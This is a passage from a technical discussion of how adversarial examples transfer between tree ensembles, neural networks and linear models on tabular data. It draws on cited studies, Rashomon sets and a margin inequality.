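On all three datasets, RLN's examples also fooled XGBoost more often than the forest's examples did. If tree ensembles failed for reasons specific to trees, we would expect the forest's examples to fool XGBoost more often. The result is evidence that the cause lies in the data, but it is not decisive. Examples from some of the other networks transferred worse to XGBoost than the forest's did, and the attack on the forest may have produced weaker examples because it could not use gradients.

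Djilani and colleagues used unaltered data as their control, so we cannot tell from their results how much damage random changes would have done. The credit data provide a partial substitute for a random-change control. The forest was 55.4 percent accurate on examples made for STG, another of the networks, but only 7.8 percent accurate on examples made for RLN under the same distance limit. So not every change the attack produced was enough to break the forest. However, the attack mostly failed against STG itself, which still classified 52.6 percent correctly, so the examples made for STG may have been altered less effectively than those made for RLN.

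Two-class problems also leave no way to check whether two models make the same mistake. With ten digits, this check is possible, and the same mistake is better evidence of a shared feature than two different ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes earlier work on large image networks in which examples that made other models err in some way were easy to find, but examples designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely transferred with that label. With two classes, as in most security applications, there is only one wrong label, so this difference disappears.

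### When transfer fails

Examples made for the forest did not change RLN's accuracy on the patient data, though a direct attack reduced it from 77.5 to 60.9 percent. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also reports that adversarial examples do not always transfer between vulnerable models. A lack of transfer does not show that the models fail for different reasons.

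Models can depend on different fragile features in the same data. Suppose two variables each separate the classes perfectly but always lie within 0.04 of 0.5. If one stump uses the first variable and another uses the second, the smallest change that fools one leaves the other unaffected. Both are vulnerable because training rewarded a predictive pattern without regard to its fragility. This limit on transfer matters especially for tree ensembles, because their smallest adversarial changes often alter few variables.

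Models can also use the same feature but place their boundaries at slightly different points. If one tree splits a variable at 0.50 and another at 0.52, a change from 0.49 to 0.501 changes only the first tree's prediction. The nearest adversarial example is the least likely to transfer, because it lies just past one model's boundary. Larger changes transfer more easily, but random changes of the same size would also do more damage.

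Failed transfer can be poor evidence that two models are vulnerable for different reasons, as Papernot and colleagues' experiments within single model types show. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94 percent of each other's adversarial examples, and networks misclassified at least 49 percent. Transfer was weaker between decision trees, but the trees came from the same algorithm and the same kind of data, so whatever makes one fragile very probably makes the others fragile too.

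Papernot and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer weakly between trees because trees are not differentiable, but small changes to the inputs and differently placed thresholds are more plausible reasons. Non-differentiability could make an attack harder to construct, but it cannot protect a tree from an example that already exists, since the tree only has to classify it. In Papernot and colleagues' own comparison across model types, the tree was the easiest model to fool.

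### Trees that disagree

A more systematic study of similar trees uses a Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose performance on a dataset is within a small margin of the best. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, computed such sets for small decision trees. They attacked the best tree on each dataset, then measured how accurate the other trees were on the altered inputs and how often each one disagreed with the best tree on ordinary inputs.

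Trees that disagreed more with the best tree tended to be more accurate on the inputs altered to fool it. Part of this follows from an inequality. If $S'$ is the set of altered inputs, $L(f)$ is a tree's error rate on it and $H(f, \hat f)$ is the share of $S'$ on which the tree $f$ disagrees with the attacked tree $\hat f$, then

$$\left| L(f) - L(\hat f) \right| \leq H(f, \hat f).$$

If the attack makes the best tree misclassify every altered input, and another tree gives the same answer on 90 percent of those inputs, the other tree must misclassify at least 90 percent of them. The inequality concerns disagreement on the altered inputs, and with two classes it is little more than a count of errors. Empirically, disagreement on ordinary inputs, which one can measure before any attack, predicts which trees the attack will fail against.

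For linear models, Hsu and colleagues give an exact version. When an attacker moves an input by an ℓ2 distance $\eta$ in the worst direction for a model with weights $\hat w$, another model with weights $w$ loses

$$\eta \, \|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat w)$$

from the margin by which it gets the answer right. If the two weight vectors point the same way, the second model suffers the full effect of a change of that size. At an angle of 60 degrees it suffers half, and at 90 degrees none. A model at 90 degrees can still be very fragile in its own worst direction.

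Individual models in a Rashomon set are not necessarily robust. Hsu and colleagues prove that a short rule list, which is a one-sided decision tree, is vulnerable when an attacker can flip one or a few yes-or-no variables, unless one class greatly outnumbers the other. Switching to another tree after an attack helps because the new tree has different weak points, but an attacker who knew the new tree could look for those instead.

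Two trees of nearly the same accuracy may be fooled by largely different inputs. This fits the non-robust feature account if a dataset contains many patterns that are about equally predictive and equally fragile, and each tree learns only some of them. But trees with accidental boxes in different places would produce the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, one could relabel the altered inputs, train a new tree on them, and test it on ordinary data, as Ilyas and colleagues did with networks.
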